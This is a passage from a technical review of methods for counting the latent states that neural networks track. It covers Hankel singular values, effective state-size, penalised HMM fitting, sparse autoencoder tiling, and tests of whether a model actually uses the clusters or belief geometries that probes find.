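Ezoe and Sato trained a four-layer network to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Each layer contained 16 state-space models with 128 states each, and the network was 82.2% accurate. Few of the Hankel singular values were small, which suggested that truncation would reduce accuracy. Balanced truncation to 64 states lowered accuracy to 50.1%, which is chance level, and truncation to 8 states gave 50.4%.

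After further training, however, the 8-state network reached 84.1% accuracy, higher than the original network. Some of this gain came from the extra training, since the 128-state network reached 83.6% when it was also trained further. A network with only four states per model from the start reached 79.5%. The task therefore needed far fewer than 128 states, even though all 128 mattered to the trained network's computation.

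Schwerdtner and colleagues made layers easier to shrink by adding the sum of their Hankel singular values to the training loss (a nuclear-norm penalty). They proved that this sum changes smoothly with the weights, although individual values do not always do so, and ordinary gradient training therefore works. After training, they applied balanced truncation, varying the number of states kept in each layer so that every layer retained the same share of its sum. The table shows test accuracy in percent with and without the penalty.

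| Task | States per layer | 60% removed | 80% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, pixel by pixel | 384 | 81.8 / 71.3 | 81.4 / 21.1 | 51.1 / 9.8 |
| Handwritten digits, pixel by pixel | 128 | 99.5 / 91.3 | 98.9 / 11.1 | 87.0 / 10.6 |
| Film reviews, letter by letter | 192 | 87.3 / 71.5 | 87.0 / 51.3 | 86.4 / 50.0 |
| Connected paths in large images | 256 | 87.7 / 56.1 | 54.0 / 50.2 | 52.0 / 50.1 |

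Chance level is 10% for the first two tasks and 50% for the others. With the penalty, about 19 states per layer were enough for the film reviews, and about 77 for the photographs. The path task, whose sequences have 16,384 steps, needed more states. Its accuracy was still 82.8% with 70% of the states removed, but fell almost to chance when more were removed.

The data and basic architecture were the same with and without the penalty, so the order of a trained layer depends on how it was trained as well as on what it learned. The penalised networks give an upper limit on the number of states that such layers need for a given accuracy. They don't show how many states an ordinary network tracks, and the method can't be used to find this for an existing model because the penalty has to be present during training. A collapse after plain truncation also doesn't prove that all the deleted states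 were necessary. On the film reviews, an earlier pruning method that used no penalty kept 88.5% accuracy with 60% of the states removed, though on a slightly different architecture.

In *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models*, Chahine, Rus and Nazari (2025) use the same singular values to delete states during training. Their networks, which started large and shrank, performed better than networks trained at the smaller size from the start. Together with Ezoe and Sato's results from retrained networks, this suggests that extra states help a network find a good solution that it could then run with fewer states.

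### Effective state-size

Balanced truncation requires fixed matrices, but in attention and in newer recurrent layers such as Mamba's, the matrices depend on the input. *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size* (Parnichkun, Tumma and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to these layers. For a fixed input sequence, most such layers compute $y = Tu$, where $T_{ij}$ is the weight of input $j$ in output $i$. For an attention head, $T$ is the attention matrix. No output depends on later inputs, so $T$ is zero above the diagonal.

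The effective state-size at position $i$ is the rank of the submatrix $H_i$ that has the outputs from $i$ onwards as its rows and the inputs before $i$ as its columns. If we run the three-state example for six steps and cut in the middle, the submatrix is

$$H_4 = \begin{pmatrix} 1.06 & 1.4 & 2 \\ 0.854 & 1.06 & 1.4 \\ 0.7186 & 0.854 & 1.06 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This is the earlier Hankel matrix with its columns in reverse order, and its rank is again two.

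For a fixed $T$, the rank of $H_i$ is the smallest possible state size. The proof follows that of the Hankel rank theorem but allows the recurrence's matrices to change at every step. In any recurrence that computes $T$, the submatrix $H_i$ factors through the state, so the state can't be smaller than the rank. To construct a state of that size, we factor each submatrix as $H_i = O_i R_i$, where $O_i$ has as many columns as the rank, and define the state as $R_i$ times the past inputs. The first rows of $O_i$ then give the output matrix, the last columns of $R_i$ give the input matrix, and comparing $R_i$ with $R_{i+1}$ gives the state update.

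The effective state-size depends on whether the state includes the current input. If $y_k = u_k + u_{k-1}$, a layer has to carry only the previous input forward, so the effective state-size is one. Zhou and colleagues get two for the same example, because they require a state from which the output can be recovered after the current input has arrived. The sum alone can't be that state because it doesn't determine the next sum. The input pairs 0, 1 and 1, 0 both add up to 1, but if the next input is 0, the next sum is 1 for the first pair and 0 for the second.

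Rounding and weak connections give $H_i$ many tiny singular values, so Parnichkun and colleagues use two graded versions. The tolerance version counts the singular values above a threshold $\tau$. No recurrence with fewer states than this count can reproduce $H_i$ with an error of $\tau$ or less, measured as the largest singular value of the difference. The entropy version is the effective rank of $H_i$, computed from its singular values. For the matrix above, the tolerance version gives two at $\tau = 0.01$ and one at $\tau = 0.2$, while the entropy version gives 1.17. The entropy version does not depend on the overall size of $H_i$, so a layer whose connections to the past have all decayed almost to zero can still get a high value.

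### Why it is only a lower bound when the operator depends on the input

Suppose a layer receives the ages of Ann and Bob, and a later token specifies which one to retrieve. If the token specifies Ann's age, $T$ gives Bob's age no weight in any later output, and the submatrix has rank one. The construction in the proof would then store only Ann's age, but that choice depends on the later token. A real layer must store both ages because it hasn't received that token yet.

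Parnichkun and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Each submatrix still factors through the layer's actual state, so the state can't be smaller than the rank, but it may have to be larger. The effective state-size of such a layer therefore measures how much of the past the layer uses on one sequence. The rank also leaves out information that the layer needs to compute $T$. Softmax attention, for example, must keep its earlier key vectors to compute the attention weights, but the rank calculation takes those weights as given.

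Several recent papers also measure the rank of the memory in linear attention, a matrix to which each token adds the product of a key vector and a value vector. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) divides the memory's effective rank by the largest possible rank to measure how fully a layer uses it. *SPARE* (2026) counts the singular values needed to reach a chosen share of the matrix's squared Frobenius norm. It also cites earlier findings from pretrained models that many memories have low rank and that the rank varies widely between layers and heads. *When the Gradient Sees Rank* (2026) instead controls how many associations a model has to store and caps the rank during training.

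The rank of a memory matrix is not the number of latent states. A 64-by-64 memory that holds one key–value pair has rank one, but specifying that matrix takes 127 numbers, and the matrix may be completely different after another text. *SPARE* similarly warns that the informative directions may change over time.

### Recall tasks

Parnichkun and colleagues tested whether effective state-size tracks memory use in multi-query associative recall, a task in which the model reads a list of key–value pairs and must later produce the right value for each key. The lists had 8 to 128 pairs, and the sequences had 64 to 2,048 tokens. The models used softmax attention or one of three kinds of linear attention, in which the memory decays at a rate that depends on the input, at a learned fixed rate, or not at all.

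Across these models, accuracy correlated much more strongly with effective state-size per pair than with available state per pair. The correlation largely disappeared when effective state-size was not divided by the number of pairs. For example, a raw effective state-size of 30 may be plenty for 8 pairs but far too small for 128.

Models failed in two ways. Some with only eight states per channel used nearly all of them and still had too few for long lists. Others had enough states but used only a small part of them. The second failure, which the researchers call state collapse, affected both kinds of decaying linear attention at 128 pairs. These models overtook the one without decay after the researchers added a penalty that pushed the decay factors in the second attention layer towards one, so that memories faded more slowly. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, although slower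 decay could also have helped in ways that the rank doesn't capture.

Effective state-size also predicted how well a layer could be shrunk. The researchers trained smaller layers, with 16 to 128 states, to imitate layers with 256 states. At every smaller size they tried, the copy's error was larger when the original had a higher effective state-size.

Effective state-size does not directly measure what a task requires. In one softmax model, it rose sharply early in training and then declined steadily, even after the model had solved the task. Measuring it at two checkpoints with the same accuracy can therefore give different counts.

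### Delimiters in language models

In language models, effective state-size changes from token to token. Parnichkun and colleagues gave pretrained models unrelated sentences with a separator token between them. In Falcon Mamba 7B, effective state-size dipped at each separator. Replacing the separators with full stops made the dips much smaller, while the values for attention models of similar size hardly changed. Llama3-8B showed similar dips in C++ code at the closing brackets of blocks.

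The researchers then trained four language models with a billion parameters each under identical conditions. The dips were clearest with softmax attention, followed by linear attention with input-dependent decay. They were barely visible with fixed decay and absent without decay. Three of the models had similar overall prediction error but differed in how well they predicted the second token of a pair that had already appeared in the text. Their ranking on this measure matched their ranking by how clear the dips were.

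Parnichkun and colleagues interpret the dips as a sign that a model can reset its memory, and conclude that this ability helps recall. They compared only four models, so other differences between the architectures could explain the match. The tolerance at which dips appeared ranged from 0.01 for softmax attention to 1 for fixed decay. These tolerances are hard to compare because each row of a softmax attention matrix sums to one, while the rows for the linear layers don't.

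A dip does not prove that a model has discarded information. The submatrix depends on the tokens that come later, and a sentence about mangoes does little to help predict a later one about giraffes. A transformer also still keeps its keys and values for the earlier sentence. One could test this by placing a question about the first sentence after the separator and checking whether the dip disappears.

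### Why layer counts do not add up

Effective state-size describes one layer, and adding it up across layers can overcount the state the whole network needs. For example, suppose one linear layer computes $y_k = 0.9\,y_{k-1} + u_k$ and the next computes $z_k = y_k - 0.9\,y_{k-1}$. Each layer has to store one number, so the total is two. But the second layer undoes the first, so $z_k = u_k$, and the two together need no memory.

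Different layers can also store the same information. If two layers each carry forward the belief about the two-state process, their counts sum to two, although the network tracks one number. Channels within a layer can duplicate each other in the same way. Parnichkun and colleagues compute a value for each channel and add up the values, which is correct if the channels can receive any inputs, but in a trained network many channels may carry nearly the same signal.

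For layers with fixed matrices, the sum over layers is an upper limit on the state the network needs, because a program that keeps every layer's minimal state can run the whole network. For input-dependent layers, the sum may be too low, because each layer's value is only a lower bound on the state that layer needs. It may also be too high because of duplication and cancellation.

Experiments by Parnichkun and colleagues suggest that the total effective state-size across layers would not be very informative. They trained networks with four attention layers in all 16 possible arrangements of softmax and gated linear attention. Accuracy on the recall task followed the highest effective state-size among the softmax layers more closely than their average, and it showed no clear relation to the effective state-size of the gated layers.

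## Fitting too many states and penalising the excess

Researchers can fit one model to the behaviour of the whole network instead of adding up the states of separate layers. They give the model more states than it should need, penalise its complexity, and count the states that remain.

A dynamical model, such as an HMM, describes how a state changes from one token to the next, so the components that remain after the penalty are hidden states or state variables. A sparse autoencoder describes one activation at a time, and the components that remain are units, the elements of its dictionary.

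### Spare states in a hidden Markov model

Without a penalty on the number of states, a fitted model can use more states than it needs without lowering the likelihood. In the two-state process, we can replace state A with two identical copies and flip a coin to choose between them whenever the process enters A. Every sequence has the same probability under this three-state model as under the original, so no amount of data can distinguish the two. Adding a third state that the process never enters also leaves these probabilities unchanged.

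van Havre, Rousseau and colleagues (2016), in *Overfitting hidden Markov models with an unknown number of states*, looked for a prior that leaves spare states empty instead of turning them into copies. They give each row of the transition matrix a Dirichlet prior, which has one positive weight per state. A weight acts like a number of transitions observed before the data arrive. If state $i$ has made $n_i$ transitions and none of them led to a spare state with weight $a$, the expected probability of moving there is about $a/n_i$. With two occupied states, this adds up to about $2a$ visits over the whole sequence, ignoring the observations. A weight of 1 therefore sends about two visits to the spare state each time the fitting procedure redraws the hidden sequence, and a weight of 0.01 sends about 0.02.

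van Havre and colleagues prove that the total long-run probability of the spare states shrinks to zero as the data grow, under these conditions:

- The data come from an HMM with fewer states than the model, and all its transition probabilities are positive.
- The model uses the right family of emission distributions, and this family is smooth enough that different mixtures of its members can be told apart.
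- Every row has a large weight on the same state and a small weight $a$ on each of the others.
- The large weight is above a threshold that rises steeply with the number of states.
- For a model with $K$ states and $m$ free emission parameters per state, the small weight satisfies

$$a < \frac{m}{2(K^2 - 3K + 4)}.$$

If there are four states with one parameter each, $a$ must be below 1/16. The test of this case used 10,000 observations from a two-state HMM. The table gives the share of samples from the fitted model that used two, three or four states.

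| Large weight | Small weight | Two states | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 88% | 11% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 172 | 172 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 172 | 0.01 | 97% | 3% | 0% |
| 172 | 0.0001 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Every row used the same observations, so the change in prior alone reduced the count from four to two. A prior with equal weights of 1 makes all transition probabilities equally likely, but it kept every spare state in use.

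Only the two rows that combine a large weight of 172 with a small weight of 0.01 or 0.0001 meet the theorem's conditions, which are probably stricter than necessary. For ten states, the large weight must exceed a threshold above 15,000, and a weight of that size distorts the transition probabilities. In a ten-state model of a two-state process, one of these probabilities came close to its true value only after about a million observations.

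### Relevance determination and the nuclear norm

Automatic relevance determination, which David MacKay and Radford Neal developed for neural networks in the 1990s, does something similar for models whose states are numbers. It gives each state variable's weights a zero-mean Gaussian prior with its own variance, then chooses the variances that make the data most probable. If the prior variance for a variable's weights goes to zero, the weights do too, and the variable drops out of the model.

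Take a variable with a single weight, whose estimate $\hat w$ has an error variance of $s^2$. Under a prior variance of $v$, the estimate has a total variance of $v + s^2$, so the best choice is

$$v = \max(0,\ \hat w^2 - s^2).$$

The method keeps a variable if its estimated weight is more than one standard error from zero. With normally distributed errors, it keeps a useless variable about 32% of the time, or about 62% if the model assumes a standard error half the true size. In practice, researchers also discard variables whose fitted variance is merely small, which reintroduces a cutoff. For HMMs, van Havre and colleagues note that variational fitting methods also seem to remove spare states, but that no theory explains when this happens.

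In a linear model, the number of states is the rank of a Hankel matrix. Penalising the rank directly is difficult because it changes only in whole steps and minimising it is computationally intractable in general. The usual substitute is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. *Robust Subspace System Identification via Weighted Nuclear Norm Optimization* (Sadigh, Ohlsson and colleagues, 2013) describes it as the largest convex function that never exceeds the rank, which is true for matrices whose singular values are at most 1. Convexity guarantees that any local minimum is also a global one.

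If we look for a matrix $X$ close to a measured matrix $H$ by minimising

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert X - H \rVert_F^2 + \mu \lVert X \rVert_*,$$

the solution lowers every singular value of $H$ by $\mu$ and sets those below $\mu$ to zero. The two-state process had a block with singular values of 1.416, 0.111 and 0. With $\mu = 0.05$ they become 1.366, 0.061 and 0, so the count is two. With $\mu = 0.2$ only the first survives. The penalty therefore works like a threshold, except that it also shrinks the values it keeps.

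Its advantage over simple truncation is that one can minimise the nuclear norm over only those matrices that give each string a single probability. Hansson, Liu and Vandenberghe (2012), in *Subspace System Identification via Weighted Nuclear Norm Optimization*, do this for recorded outputs. They look for an adjusted output sequence $y$ that minimises

$$\lVert G(y) \rVert_* + \lambda \lVert y - y_{\text{meas}} \rVert^2,$$

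where $G(y)$ is the matrix whose rank gives the order. Here a small $\lambda$ means a strong charge for rank. They then pass the adjusted outputs to a standard subspace method.

On simulated systems with 4 to 20 states, the best version predicted validation data better than the standard method alone in 91.5% of cases, but the gain was substantial in only slightly more than 10%. The comparison favours the penalised method, because the researchers tried 20 values of $\lambda$ and kept the one that did best on the same validation data. The penalty also didn't determine the order, which the standard method still chose by thresholding singular values. Where the penalty improved the fit, the order was often unchanged or one state higher. Schwerdtner and colleagues' penalty on Hankel singular values is also a nuclear norm, but it is applied during training, so it changes the network instead of measuring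 how many states it tracks.

### Wrong noise models fill the spare states

All these methods assume that the model is right except for its number of states. Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017), in *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, tested what happens when that assumption fails. Their examples come from animal tracking, where a two-state HMM might represent resting and travelling, and each state emits step lengths from a gamma distribution. They changed one detail of this process at a time, always keeping two true states, and generated 100 datasets of 5,000 observations each. They then fitted ordinary gamma HMMs with two to five states.

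They compared three criteria for choosing the number of states. With $p$ parameters, $T$ observations and a maximised likelihood $L$, the Akaike criterion (AIC) minimises $-2\log L + 2p$, and the Bayesian criterion (BIC) minimises $-2\log L + p\log T$. For 5,000 observations, the penalty per parameter is about four times as large in BIC as in AIC. The third, ICL, also favours models whose states are clearly distinct. The table gives the percentage of datasets for which each criterion selected two states.

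| Detail the fitted model left out | AIC | BIC | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 100 | 100 |
| Heavy-tailed emissions in one state | 0 | 0 | 26 |
| Outliers in 0.5% of observations | 0 | 30 | 58 |
| Switching that depends on the time of day | 0 | 14 | 100 |
| Differences between individuals | 3 | 79 | 96 |
| A different distribution of time spent in a state | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Switching that depends on the last two states | 0 | 2 | 92 |
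| Correlated observations within a state | 0 | 5 | 100 |

With heavy-tailed emissions, BIC chose three states for every dataset. A mixture of two gamma distributions can approximate the heavy-tailed one, and two hidden states with the same outgoing transitions behave exactly like such a mixture. The third state therefore improves the predictions, and only a very large complexity penalty would remove it. ICL did better here because the true states were well separated, but it can merge true states whose emissions overlap.

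More data makes this worse, as *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (2020) proves for mixtures, which are HMMs without memory. As the data grow, the posterior settles on the true number of components if the component distributions are right, but if they are even slightly wrong, the posterior probability of any particular number goes to zero. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) describes such errors in the component distributions as frequent and perhaps unavoidable in practice.

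For a trained network, the risk of counting too many states depends on whether we fit the HMM to tokens or activations. An HMM fitted to tokens can give each state any distribution over the vocabulary, so its emissions can't have the wrong shape. But no finite HMM generates the sequences from Bloch Walk, so the estimated number of states would keep growing with more data. An HMM fitted to activations usually assumes that each state's activations have a Gaussian distribution. The activations of a network trained on Mess3 form a fractal, with clusters inside clusters, so the fit could keep adding states to cover smaller and smaller clusters, even though the process has only three states.

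The best remedy is to put the missing detail into the model. Pohle and colleagues suggest checking the residuals and, for heavy tails, using a mixture of distributions within a state. Sadigh and colleagues similarly handle outliers in a linear model by adding a separate error term for each time step and penalising its absolute size. These terms can absorb a few bad readings without raising the rank.

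### What a sparse autoencoder counts

A sparse autoencoder doesn't model how a state changes. It encodes an activation $x$ as a list of non-negative numbers $f$, one per unit, and reconstructs it as $\hat x$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat x = W_d f + b_d,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j,$$

usually with the columns of $W_d$ held to length 1, so that the autoencoder can't avoid the penalty by shrinking $f$. Some versions charge for the number of active units instead, or keep only the $k$ largest entries of $f$.

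This loss doesn't refer to future tokens, so units can represent position, spelling or anything else in the activation. Even if the activation encodes only a latent state, the number of units can differ from the number of dimensions, because $f$ can't be negative and a coordinate that varies on both sides of its average therefore generally takes two units. An autoencoder for the language model Gemma-2-9B has 16,384 units, of which about 68 are active on an average token, and neither count is an estimate of the number of latent states the model tracks.

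A circle shows how far the count can drift from the dimension. Suppose a network stores an angle as a point on a circle of radius 1, which takes two dimensions. An autoencoder has $n$ units spread evenly around the circle and activates only the nearest one. A point at an angle $\varphi$ from its unit then has a squared error of $\sin^2\varphi$ at best. Averaging over the unit's arc gives a mean squared error of

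$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\sin(2\pi/n)}{2\pi/n}\right) \approx \frac{\pi^2}{3n^2}.$$

The error is about 0.18 for 4 units, 0.050 for 8 and 0.0057 for 24. Doubling the number of units cuts it to about a quarter. It never reaches zero, so adding more units always reduces it further.

If two units may be active at once, four units along the positive and negative axes reconstruct every point exactly. But their activations sum to 1.27 on average, compared with about 1.00 when there are 24 units and only one is active at a time. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the total loss is about 0.127 for the four units and 0.105 for the 24. The sparsity penalty is meant to remove excess units, but here it leads to a lower loss for the solution with six times as many.

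### Tiling, splitting and absorption

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, call this tiling and ask how many units it could use up in a large autoencoder. (A feature manifold is a feature that varies along a curve or surface, like the angle above.) They treat training as dividing $N$ units among features. Feature $i$ occurs with frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a manifold with $n$ units falls as $n^{-\beta}$.

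If every feature is either present or absent, each needs one unit, and the autoencoder finds the $N$ most common. If the features are manifolds, the number found grows in proportion to $N$ when $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$. When $\beta$ is smaller, extra units reduce the loss more by tiling common manifolds than by representing rare features, and the number found grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, an autoencoder with ten times as many units finds about five times as many features. One manifold can be enough to make tiling limit the number found. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an autoencoder with 100 million units found 3 million features.

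Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real autoencoders behave this way. They measured $\beta$ at about 0.05 for hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, and the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 units. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss levelled off at about two units per dimension. A likely reason is that a ReLU unit tuned to a narrow arc at one radius responds to a wider arc at a larger radius and not at all at a smaller one. Michaud and colleagues consider varying distances more realistic. If they are right, tiling may be a minor problem.

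Their estimate of $\alpha$ is less convincing. They infer an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7 from two Gemma autoencoders, in which the firing frequencies of units fall with rank as powers of −0.57 and −0.74. But by their definition the power is $-(1+\alpha)$, so $\alpha$ would be negative and these autoencoders would be in the harmless regime.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for tiling directly. They built artificial activations from 48 known manifolds, such as circles, spheres and helices, and trained autoencoders with 512 units and different limits on how many could be active. When about four units were active per input, a small fixed group of units spanned each manifold. When fewer were active, unrelated units covered separate pieces of it, and when more were active, many redundant units responded to each point. The limit therefore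 changed how many units the same manifold occupied.

They then trained five kinds of autoencoder on activations from Llama-3.1-8B and examined concepts such as days, colours and years. Reconstruction kept improving as they allowed more units per concept, and levelled off only when the units well outnumbered the dimensions the concept spans. When the concept was years, most of the autoencoders had some units for the decade and others for the final digit, which fired once every ten years. This is good evidence that units outnumber dimensions for these concepts, though the researchers chose the concepts and generated the texts from templates.

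Excess units can appear without any curve through splitting, in which several specialised units replace one general unit. Shi and colleagues describe an example by Makelov and colleagues in which the data are a mixture of two Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions. A random dictionary of 1,000 units has a lower loss than the best dictionary of two units over a wide range of penalty weights.

Absorption changes what each unit represents but not the number of units. Suppose one unit detects words that begin with S and another detects the word "short". Both should be active on "short", and the penalty counts both activations. If the second unit's direction also includes the "begins with S" direction, the first can stay inactive, and the reconstruction is just as good with half the penalty. Shi and colleagues report that researchers found this case in an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B. Counting the inputs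 on which the first unit fires would therefore underestimate how often the model represents "begins with S".

### Choosing the penalty weight

The penalty weight determines the count, so one remedy is to compute the count at every weight, known as the penalty path. Sadigh and colleagues show how to find the weight above which the fitted output is zero, which limits the range to search. They then try a grid of weights and choose one by looking for a bend in the error curve or by using held-out data.

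Suppose that errors in the two-state process's block raise its third singular value from 0 to 0.02. Penalising the nuclear norm then gives three states for weights below 0.02, two for weights from 0.02 to 0.111, and one for weights from 0.111 to 1.416. The correct count, two, holds over a fairly narrow range, and a researcher who chose the count with the widest range would choose one state. To choose correctly, the researcher has to know the size of the errors. The singular values of OLMo-7b's logits fall as a power law, so halving the weight multiplies the count by about 3.6, whatever the starting weight.

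The most common way to choose the number of states is by held-out loss, but this measures prediction, which extra states often harm little. AIC is equivalent to cross-validation for large samples, and in Pohle and colleagues' simulations, selecting by AIC gave too many states for 63% of the datasets even when the model was otherwise correct. For an autoencoder that tiles a circle, both training error and error on new points fall with every added unit, so selecting by held-out error would never favour fewer units.

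Dabholkar and Barak (2024), in *When predict can also explain*, use simulated recordings of neurons to demonstrate the problem. They generated data from an HMM that cycles through four states, then trained 400 HMMs with 4 to 15 states to predict some neurons from the others. All of them predicted well, and the true state could be read from any of them, but many also contained states and transitions that the true process lacks. Some had an extra branch of states leading into the correct cycle, with emissions so similar to the true ones that the predictions hardly suffered.

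One way to penalise excess states is to freeze each trained model and use only a few recordings to fit new outputs for neurons it has not seen. If a model splits one true state into two copies that are visited equally often, each copy's output has to be estimated from half as many observations, which doubles the variance of the estimate. In a test with six recordings, models with fewer extra dynamics scored higher than others that predicted almost equally well. Because the test ranks models by how much they carry beyond what prediction needs, it could help choose between model sizes with nearly the same held-out loss.

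Researchers can also repeat the fit from different random starting points (seeds) and keep what recurs. Shi and colleagues report that 94% of the 3,072 units in one autoencoder had a close match in another trained from a different seed. In another study they review, the units that didn't recur had little effect individually but lay mostly in subspaces that did recur. Bhalla and colleagues' explanation is that many different tilings represent the same manifold equally well, so the units can change between runs while the space they span stays the same. But agreement between runs doesn't rule out a systematic error. With heavy-tailed emissions, BIC chose the same wrong number of states for all 100 datasets.

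### Belief geometries in Gemma-2-9B

If subspaces are more stable than units, it makes sense to group the units before counting. Levinson (2026) uses such groups in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* to look for belief states in a language model. Beliefs over a set of hidden states fill a simplex, a shape with one corner per hidden state, such as a triangle for three states or a tetrahedron for four.

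The method sorts the unit directions of the autoencoder for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B into groups that each lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, once with 512 groups and once with 768. It then computes each group's total contribution to the activation on ordinary web text. A second network fits these contributions as mixtures of two to seven corner points, and a bend in its error curve determines the number of corners. The search ignores shapes with two corners because a line segment looks the same as an ordinary linear feature, so it would miss a belief like that of the two-state process.

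Levinson first checked the method on a small transformer trained on a process with five independent parts, three Mess3s and two Bloch Walks. Five groups of units each matched a different part, and the method found the correct three corners for the Mess3 groups. Linear regression from the groups to the true beliefs had an average R² of 0.61 on held-out data, ranging from 0.31 to 0.89. These figures come from the best of many settings for the autoencoder and the grouping, and on a language model there are no true beliefs to guide that choice. Bloch Walks are also an awkward test for this method because their states lie in a disc, which has no corners.

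In Gemma, 13 groups of 4 to 26 units passed the geometric screening; 11 had three corners and 2 had four. Levinson recognised that units tiling some other feature could produce the same shapes. The main test is therefore whether a point's position in the simplex predicts the model's next-token probabilities better than any single unit in the group does. It uses the 50 tokens whose probabilities vary most, and treats points near the corners separately from points in the interior.

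| Result | Candidate groups (13) | Control groups (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Passed near the corners | 3 | 0 |
| Passed in the interior | 4 | 0 |
| Passed both | 2 | 0 |
| Passed at least one | 5 | 0 |

The three controls were random groups of units that had passed the same screening. That is too few for a strong comparison. If controls were as likely to succeed as candidates, all five successes would still fall among the 13 candidates about 29% of the time.

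The test is also easier to pass than it may seem, because Levinson compared a position in a triangle, which consists of two numbers, with one unit at a time. Two unrelated features that both affect the next token could also pass. Comparing the position with the best pair of units would be more informative. Levinson acknowledges that one of the two groups that passed both tests, a group of 26 units, may combine several overlapping distinctions.

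A group of six units that seems to track grammatical person passed the test near the corners, and pushing activations towards its corners changed the generated text more reliably than it did for any other group. But the group failed in the interior, where its position predicted essentially nothing (R² of −0.003, against 0.093 for the best single unit). A belief would be uncertain at interior points, so this group looks more like a set of separate categories than a graded belief. Levinson describes the results as preliminary evidence, and they don't give a total number of latent states for Gemma.

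## Testing whether the model uses what an estimate finds

Counting directions, clusters or units in a model's activations cannot show whether the model's output depends on them. Levinson tested for this dependence in Gemma by pushing its activations towards the corners of a simplex. A full case for a latent state requires evidence for three separate claims: a probe can recover the state from the activations, training put it there, and the model's output depends on it.

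Being able to read beliefs from a network with a probe doesn't show that the network learned them in training or that it uses them. In *Beliefs in feedback*, for example, linear probes could read the beliefs fairly well even before training. A trained network can also hold a copy of the belief that no later computation uses.

### Four clusters in a transformer's activations

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested the claims separately on small transformers. The training data came from three versions of an HMM with four hidden states and six visible symbols. The versions had the same transition probabilities but differed in how much the symbols revealed about the state. The first state emits its most common symbol with probability 0.78 in the easy version, 0.45 in the medium version and 0.24 in the hard version, where all four states emit similar mixtures of symbols. Five networks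 were trained on each version, each with two layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream. Training stopped once a network's loss came within 0.02 nats per symbol of an ideal observer's (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

A linear probe recovered the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.925 in the easy version, 0.849 in the medium one and 0.777 in the hard one. However, the same kind of probe did about equally well on untrained networks, and a probe given only the last four symbols did as well or better. The probe results are therefore no evidence that the network learned to represent these beliefs through training.

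The main test describes the activations as four discrete states, found with k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of clusters. X paired each cluster with a hidden state, choosing the pairing that agreed best with the true states on one part of the data. X then counted the transitions between clusters on unseen sequences to estimate a four-by-four table of transition probabilities. The error is the KL divergence between the true and estimated rows, averaged over the four rows.

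| Version | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled clusters | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 | 0.359 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 | 0.359 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.359 |

A table with every transition probability set to 0.25 would have an error of about 0.37. The network can't reach zero error, because it has to predict each symbol before seeing it. At that point, even the ideal observer's best guess about the hidden state is right only 56% of the time in the easy version.

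In the easy version, the clusters recovered much of the transition table, but clusters from untrained networks did almost as well. This is probably because the latest symbol nearly identifies the state, and activations differ by latest symbol even before training. Training helped only in the medium version, where it lowered the error for all five random seeds, by 0.049 on average.

The apparent failure in the hard version is difficult to interpret because of the stopping rule. The published probabilities imply that someone who knew the hidden state exactly would predict symbols only about 0.019 nats better than someone who always predicted their average frequencies. A network that ignored the context would therefore already be within 0.02 nats of the ideal observer. The hard networks' average excess loss was 0.0190 nats, so they may never have learned to track the state. Training was short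 in every version, with at most 150 weight updates, compared with 50,000 in *Beliefs in feedback*. This may also be why the probes found so little difference between trained and untrained networks.

Clustering and probing can give very different results on the same data. When X applied K-means directly to the last four symbols, the errors ranged from 0.78 to 1.03, much worse than with random labels, although a linear probe could read the beliefs from the same symbols. Clustering the features of a sparse autoencoder gave errors of 0.117, 0.258 and 0.416 for the easy, medium and hard versions, no better than those from the raw activations. This is weak evidence against sparse autoencoders in general, because X tried only one configuration and trained it for two passes over the data.

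### Swapped activations and forced states

To test whether the output depends on the clusters, X replaced activations with ones from other sequences and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. The table gives the average KL divergence between the predictions before and after the swap.

| Version | Replacement from the same cluster | Replacement from another cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.009 | 0.236 |
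| Medium | 0.007 | 0.080 |
| Hard | 0.001 | 0.003 |

The differences are large in the first two versions. But almost any sensible division into clusters would produce some difference of this kind, because a cluster consists of nearby activations, and nearby activations generally lead to similar outputs. The swaps show that the output depends on where an activation lies, and they would probably show this whether the activations were divided into three clusters or ten.

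State forcing is a stricter test because it specifies what the new output should be. X replaced the activation at one position with the centre of a cluster and compared the output with the symbol probabilities of the matching hidden state. In the easy version, the divergence from this target fell from 0.785 to 0.323, while inserting the centre of a wrong cluster raised it to 0.938. In the medium version, it fell from 0.385 to 0.188, and the wrong centre gave 0.394. In the hard version, the right and wrong centres gave nearly the same divergence, 0.022 and 0.023. Some error should remain even when forcing works, because the target is calculated as if the hidden state were known for certain, whereas a cluster's centre is an average over activations that encode uncertain beliefs.

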